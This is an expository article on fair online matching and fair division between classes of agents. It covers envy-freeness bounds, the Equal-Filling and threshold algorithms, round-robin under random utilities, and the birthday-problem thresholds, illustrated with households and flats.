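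### A limit for randomized algorithms

Hajiaghayi and colleagues also prove that no non-wasteful online algorithm for indivisible items can guarantee more than

(e² − 1)/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.761

of class envy-freeness, even with randomization. The idea is to send items that fewer and fewer agents like.

Suppose that 1,000 households in North and 1,000 in South all like the first flat. After each flat, one of these households in each district drops out and likes none of the later flats. It is always the household with the lowest chance of having received a flat so far. Consider a rule that treats both districts alike and all remaining households within them alike. A remaining household's chance of having a flat rises by 1/2,000 with the first flat, 1/1,998 with the second, 1/1,996 with the third, and so on. After t flats, this adds up to about

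½ ln(1,000/(1,000 − t)),

which reaches 1 after about 865 flats.

Each district now expects about 432 flats, and the roughly 135 households remaining in each are almost certain to have one. The last 135 flats suit only the remaining households in North and some other households in South that liked none of the earlier flats. Under non-wastefulness, nearly all of these flats go to South, which then expects about 567.

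North could house a different household in each of South's flats, because each early flat suits the household that dropped out just after that flat arrived, and the last flats suit the households that never dropped out. North therefore expects only 432/567, or about 0.76, of what it would expect from South's flats. As the numbers of households and flats grow, this ratio tends to (e² − 1)/(e² + 1).

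The best guarantee for a non-wasteful randomized algorithm thus lies between 0.5 and 0.761. Hajiaghayi and colleagues conjecture that it is 1 − 1/e.

### Dividing items on arrival

With divisible items, the planner can do better than one half without randomizing. The Equal-Filling algorithm of Hosseini and colleagues divides each arriving item equally among the classes that have an unsaturated member who likes it. Within each class, it gives the class's share first to the members who like the item and have received least so far, keeping their totals equal as they rise. If all the members of a class who like the item become saturated, the remaining classes share what is left.

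Equal-Filling is non-wasteful and (1 − 1/e)-CEF. To see why, let f(θ) be the number of members of class p who end up with a total of at least θ, for θ between 0 and 1. Let F(θ) be the total that the class's members receive if we count each member's amount only up to θ. Then F(1) is p's value, and the rate at which F grows is f. For every θ,

v_p(M_q) ≤ F(θ) + f(θ).

The term f(θ) covers the members who have at least θ, because each of them could use at most one whole item from q's holdings. The others have less than θ and never become saturated, so whenever an item arrives that one of them likes, p gets at least as much of it as q does. Members with the least are served first, so p's part goes only to members who are still below θ. p's parts of these items therefore total at most F(θ), and so do q's.

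Multiplying both sides by e^(θ−1) turns the right-hand side into the derivative of e^(θ−1)F(θ). Integrating from 0 to 1 then gives

(1 − 1/e) · v_p(M_q) ≤ F(1) = u_p(M).

The algorithm also gives each class at least 1 − 1/e of its proportional share, which is the best possible guarantee for a deterministic algorithm. For class envy-freeness, Hosseini and colleagues proved an upper limit of 3/4. In their example, two classes have three members each, and two members of each class like the first two items. If the first class gets at least half of these items in total, then one of the two members of the second class who like them gets at most half an item.

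Two more items arrive, which b1 and everyone in the first class like. The second class can end with a total value of at most 1.5, with 1 for b1 and 1/2 for b2. Non-wastefulness gives the first class at least one item's worth of each pair. The second class could get a value of 2 from the first class's share by giving the earlier items to b2 and the later ones to b1, so it has at most three quarters of the value it could get from that share.

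Hajiaghayi and colleagues lowered the limit for deterministic algorithms from 0.75 to 0.677. Equal-Filling's guarantee of 0.632 is therefore close to the best possible, and Hosseini and colleagues conjecture that it is the best.

The limit of 0.677 is lower than the 0.761 known for lotteries over indivisible items. Replacing a lottery with a division that gives each agent a fraction of each item equal to the agent's chance of winning it can create envy. If a coin toss decides whether one class gets two items or none, a second class with one member expects a value of 1/2 from those items, since it can use only one. If the first class holds half of each item instead, the second class's member could combine the halves into a value of 1.

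The fractions from Equal-Filling can still guide the matching of whole items. Hosseini and colleagues run a version of the algorithm in the background and pass its fractions to a procedure called *online correlated selection*, which picks one agent for each item. The procedure links its random choices so that it is less likely to pick one agent repeatedly and another never. Suppose an agent's fractions add up to 1. If the fractions are many and small, independent draws would pick the agent at least once with a probability of about 63%. Correlated selection raises this to at least 81%.

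The resulting matchings are non-wasteful and give each class at least 0.593 of its proportional share in expectation. But Borst and Springer note that this method does not readily guarantee class envy-freeness, because correlations affect which items a class receives together, and therefore how much another class would value those items.

### Envy-freeness and the size of the matching

Non-wastefulness ensures half of the maximum matching size, but a planner with no fairness requirement can guarantee more. Richard Karp, Umesh Vazirani and Vijay Vazirani showed in 1990 that a planner can achieve 1 − 1/e (about 0.632) of the maximum in expectation by ranking the agents at random once and giving each item to the highest-ranked unsaturated agent who likes it. No online algorithm can guarantee more. The question is how much of the difference between 0.632 and 0.5 a planner must give up for fairness.

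Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that a non-wasteful algorithm that guarantees α-CEF cannot also guarantee more than 1/(1 + α) of the maximum matching size. Suppose α = 1/2 and a city has 100 small districts of ten households each and one large district of 1,000. First, 510 flats arrive that everyone likes, and the planner must assign them all. If the large district gets ten or more, each small district could house all its households in those flats, so each must get at least five. The small districts together then need at least 500, which leaves at most ten for the large district.

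Next, ten flats arrive for each small district, and only that district's households like them. At most 1,000 households from the small districts can be housed, so the total is at most 1,010. If the city had known about all the flats in advance, it could have given the first 510 to the large district and the other 1,000 to the small ones, for a total of 1,510. The planner houses at most 67% as many, and the ratio approaches 2/3 as the number of small districts grows.

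As Borst and Springer point out, this bound is stricter than the general limit of 0.632 for online algorithms only when α exceeds about 0.58. At α = 1/2, for example, it gives 0.667. For deterministic algorithms that divide items, α cannot exceed 0.677, so the bound matters only when α is between about 0.58 and 0.677.

*Beyond the Half-Approximation*, the 2026 paper by Borst and Springer, lowers the limit for divisible items to

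1 − e^(α−1)/(1 + α).

This equals 1 − 1/e at α = 0 and falls to 1/2 at α = 1. The proof keeps the first part of the example but changes the later flats for the small districts, which originally suited all of a district's households. Now the household that has received least so far drops out after each flat, so the flats suit fewer and fewer households, and many of the later ones suit only households that already have a flat.

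With α = 1/2 and large numbers, each small district fills about 89% of its capacity, while the best matching would use 1.5 flats for every household in the small districts. The limit is therefore 0.89/1.5, or about 0.596.

Both bounds rely on the count that gives the large district at most ten of the first 510 flats. This count holds for deterministic algorithms. Borst and Springer also state their bound for randomized algorithms, but the count can fail there because the fairness condition applies only to averages. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the large district gets all 510 flats or the small districts share them equally. Each small district then expects 2.55 flats. It values the large district's flats at 5 in expectation, because it could use at most ten of them. The allocation of these 510 flats therefore satisfies 1/2-CEF in expectation, although the small districts together expect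 only 255 flats instead of 500.

An online algorithm cannot toss this coin before the first flat, because the condition would fail if no more flats came. But at each arrival it could, with a small probability, start giving every flat to the large district. The bound therefore needs a further argument for lotteries.

### Fairness up to a threshold

Hosseini and colleagues asked whether an algorithm can achieve a reasonable fraction of class envy-freeness and more than half the maximum matching size. Borst and Springer show that this is possible for both divisible and indivisible items, with an algorithm that is also non-wasteful at the agent level. Their method treats classes equally until agents reach a threshold γ between 0 and 1, then optimizes only for matching size.

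For divisible items, the algorithm divides each arriving item equally among the classes containing agents who like it and have less than γ in total. Within each class, it gives the share to whichever of these agents has the least. Once every agent who likes the item has at least γ, the algorithm gives the rest to those among them with the least, regardless of class.

The fairness guarantee is 1 − e^(−γ). The proof is the same as for Equal-Filling, except that the inequality for v_p(M_q) now holds only for θ up to γ, so the integral stops there.

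To bound the matching size, Borst and Springer divide the value of each matched fraction between the agent and the item. Let c = e^(γ−1)/(1 + γ). An agent who already has a total of z is credited with a share c of the next small amount if z is at most γ, and with a share e^(z−1) if z is larger. The item is credited with the rest. It is enough to show that every agent, together with any item that the agent likes, collects at least 1 − c:

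- If the agent ends up saturated, the agent's own credit is γc + 1 − e^(γ−1). Since e^(γ−1) = (1 + γ)c, this equals 1 − c.
- If the agent ends with at most γ, the whole item went to agents who had at most γ at the time, so the item's own credit is 1 − c.
- If the agent ends with a total x between γ and 1, the whole item went to agents who had at most x. The item's credit is at least 1 − e^(x−1), and the agent's is γc + e^(x−1) − e^(γ−1). These again add up to at least 1 − c.

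A largest possible matching consists of separate pairs of this kind, so the total credit, which equals the size of the algorithm's matching, is at least (1 − c) times the maximum size.

For indivisible items, the algorithm uses randomness instead of splitting items. Each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1, and agents with numbers up to γ form a priority group. If any unsaturated agents in this group like the arriving item, the planner picks one of their classes at random and gives the item to the first such agent in that class under a fixed order. Otherwise, the item goes to the agent with the lowest number among the unsaturated agents outside the group who like it. This guarantees γ/2-CEF in expectation and the same matching size as for divisible items.

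When γ = 0, the priority group is empty and the algorithm is the random ranking of Karp et al. When γ = 1, the group includes every agent and each item goes to a random class, much as in the rule of Hajiaghayi et al.

The formulas give the following guarantees. The last column is the upper limit on matching size for a deterministic, non-wasteful algorithm that divides items and achieves the class envy-freeness shown in the second column.

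| Threshold γ | CEF, divisible items | CEF, indivisible items | Matching size | Limit, divisible items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| 0.25 | 0.221 | 0.125 | 0.622 | 0.624 |
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.25 | 0.596 | 0.609 |
| 0.75 | 0.528 | 0.375 | 0.555 | 0.592 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.576 |

For low thresholds, the algorithm for divisible items is close to the limit. A planner who divides items can guarantee 0.22 of class envy-freeness and lose only about one percentage point of matching size. At the high end of the table, an algorithm as fair as Equal-Filling might still reach 0.576 of the maximum size instead of 0.5. Borst and Springer highlight γ = 0.7915, where the guarantee for divisible items is 0.5468 on both measures.

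Guaranteeing a larger matching sacrifices more fairness when items are indivisible. At γ = 0.5, the guaranteed matching size is almost ten percentage points higher than under the random rule, but each class is guaranteed only a quarter of class envy-freeness instead of half.

The new algorithms do not raise the best known fairness guarantees for non-wasteful online matching, which remain 1/2 for indivisible items and 1 − 1/e for divisible ones. *Online House Allocation with Subsidy* (September 2026) studies fairness between individuals instead of classes in a similar model, where houses arrive one at a time for a fixed set of agents.

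## How often the conflict arises in large random populations

The conflicts described so far come from small or carefully chosen examples. In a city with thousands of flats and households whose tastes differ, two districts may seldom need the same flats. Yokoyama and Igarashi therefore ask how likely it is that some matching is both class envy-free and non-wasteful when utilities are random. In their model, each agent's utility for each item is drawn independently from the same distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The distribution is *non-atomic*, meaning that no single value has positive probability. Ties and utilities of zero therefore have probability zero.

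### When the classes want different items

The favourite bundle of class p is the n_p items it would choose from the whole stock. If the classes' favourite bundles are disjoint, the planner can give each class its own, and then no class envies another or would gain from a further item. A matching with the highest total utility must give each class its favourite bundle in this case, because no matching can give a class more utility than that bundle.

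With random utilities, a class's favourite bundle is equally likely to be any set of n_p items, and it does not depend on what the other classes want. For two classes, the chance that the bundles are disjoint is about

exp(−n_1 · n_2 / m)

when there are many items. If two districts have ten households each, the exact chance is 33% with 100 flats, 90% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000.

For k classes, the exponent contains one such term for each pair of classes, and the terms add up to less than k² · (max n_p)² / m. The probability therefore approaches 1 if m grows faster than k² · (max n_p)². When the classes are equal in size, k · max n_p is the total number of agents n, so this condition becomes that the number of items grows faster than n².

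The theorem of Yokoyama and Igarashi states a stricter condition than their proof needs. It requires

m / log m ≥ c · (k² · max n_p)²

for some constant c > 0, which contains the fourth power of k. The proof uses only m / log m ≥ c · k² · (max n_p)². With ten classes, this lowers the right-hand side by a factor of 100. The last step of the proof also has a misprint, with m log m in place of m / log m. Read literally, it would give a lower bound that tends to 0 instead of 1.

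### Highest total value or taking turns

When the favourite bundles overlap, maximizing total utility can treat a class badly, because it favours whichever agents have the largest numbers. Yokoyama and Igarashi illustrate this with two classes of two agents and four items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (first class) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 (first class) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
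| Agent 3 (second class) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Agent 4 (second class) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The highest possible total is 13, with items 1 and 4 going to the first class and items 2 and 3 to the second. The second class gets 1 + 2 = 3. With the first class's items it could get 4, by giving item 4 to agent 3 and item 1 to agent 4, so it envies the first class. (The paper gives this value as 5, but the table allows at most 4.)

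The paper compares this matching with the result of round-robin, in which the classes take turns picking items. The first class values items 1 and 4 equally at the start, and the outcome depends on how it breaks the tie. If it takes item 4, the second class then faces a tie between items 1 and 3.

| First picks | First class ends with | Second class ends with | Values | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
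| 1, then 4 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 6 and 5 | none |
| 4, then 1 | 4 | 1 and 3 | 5 and 4 | none |
| 4, then 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 10 and 3 | second class envies first |

Yokoyama and Igarashi report only the first outcome, which removes the envy and lowers the total from 13 to 11. The second also satisfies both demands but is worse for both classes than the first. The third is the matching with the highest total value, so round-robin does not always avoid envy even in this example. All three are non-wasteful.

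Ties like these have probability zero in the random model. Round-robin also has the advantage of being non-wasteful and 1/2-CEF1 for all utilities.

### Round-robin with few spare items

The main theorem of Yokoyama and Igarashi is that, as the number of agents grows, the probability that round-robin is class envy-free and non-wasteful approaches 1. It has four conditions:

- The density of the distribution lies between two positive constants α and β everywhere from 0 to 1.
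- There are enough items: m ≥ k · max (n_p + 2).
- No class is too small: n ≤ C · (min n_p)^(5/4) for some constant C.
- The number of classes satisfies k > max(1/(2α), β/α²), and k² grows no faster than n^(1/6).

If the classes are equal in size, the second condition requires one item per agent plus two more per class. Two districts of 10,000 households each would need 20,004 flats. If the city relied on disjoint favourite bundles instead, it would need about ten billion flats for a 99% chance of success. Unequal classes need more items, because the required number is the same as if every class were as large as the largest. With classes of 74, 13 and 13 agents, for example, the condition requires 228 items for 100 agents.

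The third condition holds if each class keeps a fixed share of the population as the city grows. This condition rules out classes of one agent. Under the fourth condition, the number of classes can double only if the population becomes about 4,000 times larger.

For the uniform distribution, α and β are both 1, so any number of classes k ≥ 2 meets the theorem's lower limit. Other distributions can require more classes. For example, if the density rises steadily from 0.5 to 1.5, then β/α² is 6 and the theorem needs at least seven. The limit comes from the estimates in the proof, and Yokoyama and Igarashi leave open whether round-robin still succeeds when the conditions fail.

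The theorem is also of little use for a city of ordinary size. For each pair of classes, the proof bounds the chance of envy by a quantity that shrinks like n^(−1/5), multiplied by large constants and a factor of about (log n)^9. For a million households, n^(−1/5) is about 0.06 but (log n)^9 is about 18 billion, so the bound is far above 1. The true chance of envy may be far smaller.

### Why a class prefers the items it picked

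Under the theorem's conditions, there are enough items for every agent to get one. A class with n_p members therefore has a value close to n_p, and any envy comes from small differences in quality.

Results on random assignment show how small these differences are. Suppose each pair of a person and an item has an independent random cost, and we match s people with s items to minimize the total cost. David Aldous proved that for suitable distributions the expected minimum approaches π²/6, or about 1.64, as s grows. The total stays bounded because a larger s also gives more low-cost pairs to choose from.

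In the matching model, a pair's shortfall is 1 minus its utility. With uniform utilities, the shortfalls would total about 1.64 for a class of s members receiving s items chosen at random, so the class would get a total utility of about s − 1.64. To this class, another class's items are at best about as good as a random bundle, because it passed over them when making its own picks.

A class does better with its own items because it picked them from a larger stock. In each round, it has about k times as many items to choose from as it would have within a single bundle. Its expected shortfall is therefore at most about 1.64/k. With two districts of 1,000 households each, North expects at least 999.2 from its own flats and at most about 998.4 from South's.

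Yokoyama and Igarashi estimate a class's gain in each round by adding an imaginary item that its members rarely value highly and calculating the chance that the class would use it. The more real items there are to choose from, the smaller this chance is, and the more the class gains from its next pick.

The average difference of 0.8 reliably prevents envy only if the totals vary much less than ten or twenty from one draw to the next. They vary little because almost every pair in a best matching has a utility close to 1. If a household lived in a flat it valued much less, the class could almost always improve the matching through a short chain of moves to flats the households value highly. The number of households in such a chain grows only like log n. No single utility can then change the total by much, so the variance of the total tends to zero and the average difference is almost always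 enough to prevent envy.

### When there are fewer items than agents

The theorem does not cover a city with more households than flats, where random tastes may not prevent the conflict. Suppose two districts have 1,000 households each, utilities are uniform, and the city has 101 flats. Leaving a flat empty would be wasteful, because some household without a home values it. One district therefore gets at most 50 flats and the other at least 51.

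The district with fewer flats could match each of the 101 flats in turn to whichever of its remaining households values it most. At least 900 households always remain, so the highest utility is on average only about 0.001 below 1. All 101 flats together are therefore worth about 100.9 to the district, and any b of them are worth at least about b − 0.1. The district gets at most 50 from its own flats but could get at least about 50.9 from the other district's, so it is almost certain to be envious.

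With 100 flats, the conflict disappears. Round-robin gives each district 50 flats, which it values at more than 49.99 on average, while it values the other district's flats at about 49.95. As with identical flats, the outcome depends on whether the number of flats is a multiple of the number of districts.

The same thing happens when individual agents can hold any number of items and have additive random utilities. *Closing Gaps in Asymptotic Fair Division* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2020) reports that an envy-free allocation is then likely if m is a multiple of n and at least 2n. If m is far from any multiple of n, such an allocation can remain unlikely even when m is of the order n log n / log log n.

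### What non-wastefulness costs when each class has one agent

With single-agent classes, a matching can satisfy both demands only if each agent can have a favourite item of her own. In the random model, each agent has one favourite, which is equally likely to be any of the m items. The chance that n agents all have different favourites is

(1 − 1/m)(1 − 2/m) … (1 − (n − 1)/m).

This is the birthday problem. With 23 agents and 365 items, the chance is about 49%, the same as the chance that 23 people all have different birthdays. The product is close to exp(−n²/(2m)), so the number of items must grow in proportion to n² to keep the chance constant.

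If the planner may leave useful items unassigned, far fewer items are enough. Gan and colleagues showed that an envy-free assignment of one house to each agent is likely when the number of houses is of the order n log n. Manurangsi and Suksompong later found the exact threshold, m/n = e ≈ 2.718. For any constant ε > 0, the probability that such an assignment exists approaches 1 if m/n is at least e + ε and 0 if m/n is at most e − ε.

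| Agents | Houses at the threshold for envy-freeness | Houses for an even chance of both demands |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 272 | 7,200 |
| 1,000 | 2,718 | 721,000 |
| 10,000 | 27,183 | 72 million |

A calculation with average rates explains the number e. The agents choose one after another, each picking her favourite among the houses not yet discarded, including those already taken. If the house is free, she gets it. If another agent has it, the planner discards it and both agents choose again.

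Suppose x houses remain and y of them have an occupant. The next pick is equally likely to be any of the x houses. That house is free with probability 1 − y/x, in which case y rises by 1. Otherwise it is taken, and both x and y fall by 1. On average, y therefore changes by 1 − 2y/x, so it stops rising once half the remaining houses are occupied.

To find how many agents have a house at that point, let z = y/(x − y) be the ratio of occupied to free houses. For large numbers, the average changes in x and y lead to

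y = m · z · e^(−z).

This is highest at z = 1, where y = m/e, so the procedure can house all n agents only if m is at least about e · n.

Near the threshold, the planner has to discard many houses, each of which some agent would prefer to the one she gets. At z = 1, m/e houses are occupied and another m/e are free, so with 1,000 agents and about 2,718 houses, about 718 are discarded.

An assignment without envy between individuals is also class envy-free. Yokoyama and Igarashi point out that about e items per agent are therefore enough for a class envy-free matching that gives everyone an item, though the matching may be wasteful. When the classes are few and large, round-robin achieves this with barely one item per agent and without waste, because classes compare whole sets of items.

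### When agents agree about which items are best

Both theorems assume that one household's utility for a flat is independent of every other household's, but in a real city many households want the larger flats or those near a station.

The result reverses when two districts are of equal size and every household values flat j at the same random number w_j. A non-wasteful matching must then assign the best flats, one to each household. As in the earlier example with flats worth 3, 3 and 2, class envy-freeness requires the two districts' totals to be equal. If the values come from a non-atomic distribution, the totals are equal with probability zero, however many flats and households there are. The remaining envy may be slight, since with many flats the city can usually make the totals almost equal.

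Agreement within a class does less harm than agreement between classes. If all of North's households want flats near the river and all of South's want flats near the park, the districts do not compete. The argument from disjoint favourite bundles requires only that each class's favourite bundle is equally likely to be any set of the right size, whatever the other classes want, so preferences within a class need not be independent.

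In *Envy-Free Allocations for Random Non-Additive Valuations*, Manurangsi (2026) studies a model in which each party starts with an arbitrary valuation and the names of the items are then shuffled independently for each party. If the parties are classes, the members of a class may have identical tastes, but the tastes of different classes are independent. Manurangsi proves that, for any fixed number of parties, an envy-free allocation of all the items is almost certain to exist when the number of items is large and divisible by the number of parties. Gerdus Benadè and co-authors had already proved this for two parties.

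Manurangsi's theorem does not ensure non-wastefulness, because a class may receive more items than it can use. But if the class sizes also stay fixed, the classes' favourite bundles become almost certain to be disjoint, and the planner can then achieve both non-wastefulness and envy-freeness between classes.

The random models that use a non-atomic distribution also exclude binary utilities and any agent who values an item at zero. A household that cannot manage stairs, for example, might value a fifth-floor flat at zero. Yokoyama and Igarashi also assume the same distribution for every agent and leave different distributions for future work.

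Several experiments vary how similar agents' preferences are. *Egalitarianism of Random Assignment Mechanisms* (2015) notes that correlated preferences are common in preference data and that fairness is often hard to achieve when valuations are similar. Its simulations use the Mallows model, which generates each agent's ranking as a random variation on a shared ranking. A dispersion parameter sets the amount of variation, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for completely random ones.

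*Fair and Efficient Allocations under Lexicographic Preferences* (2020) uses the same model for five agents and up to 100 goods. Each agent compares two bundles by the best good that only one of them contains. The efficiency condition is *rank-maximality*, which requires giving as many agents as possible their first choice, then as many as possible their second, and so on. With completely random rankings and 100 goods, an allocation that was both envy-free and rank-maximal existed in roughly 90% of cases.

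The birthday calculation predicts this figure. An agent who does not get her favourite good always envies whoever has it, so avoiding envy requires all five agents to have different favourites. The chance that they do is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96, or about 90%, but it falls to zero if their rankings are identical.

*Fair in the Eyes of Others* (2019) finds the same pattern with numerical utilities, both when agents can hold several items and when each gets one house. Fewer cases have an envy-free allocation as preferences become more similar. Beyond a certain degree of similarity, every case has *unanimous envy*, meaning that all the agents agree that some agent is right to be envious.

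These experiments concern individuals. For classes, Yokoyama and Igarashi cite experiments by Benabbou and colleagues that used random utilities and film ratings. How much people agree about films may differ from how much they agree about flats.
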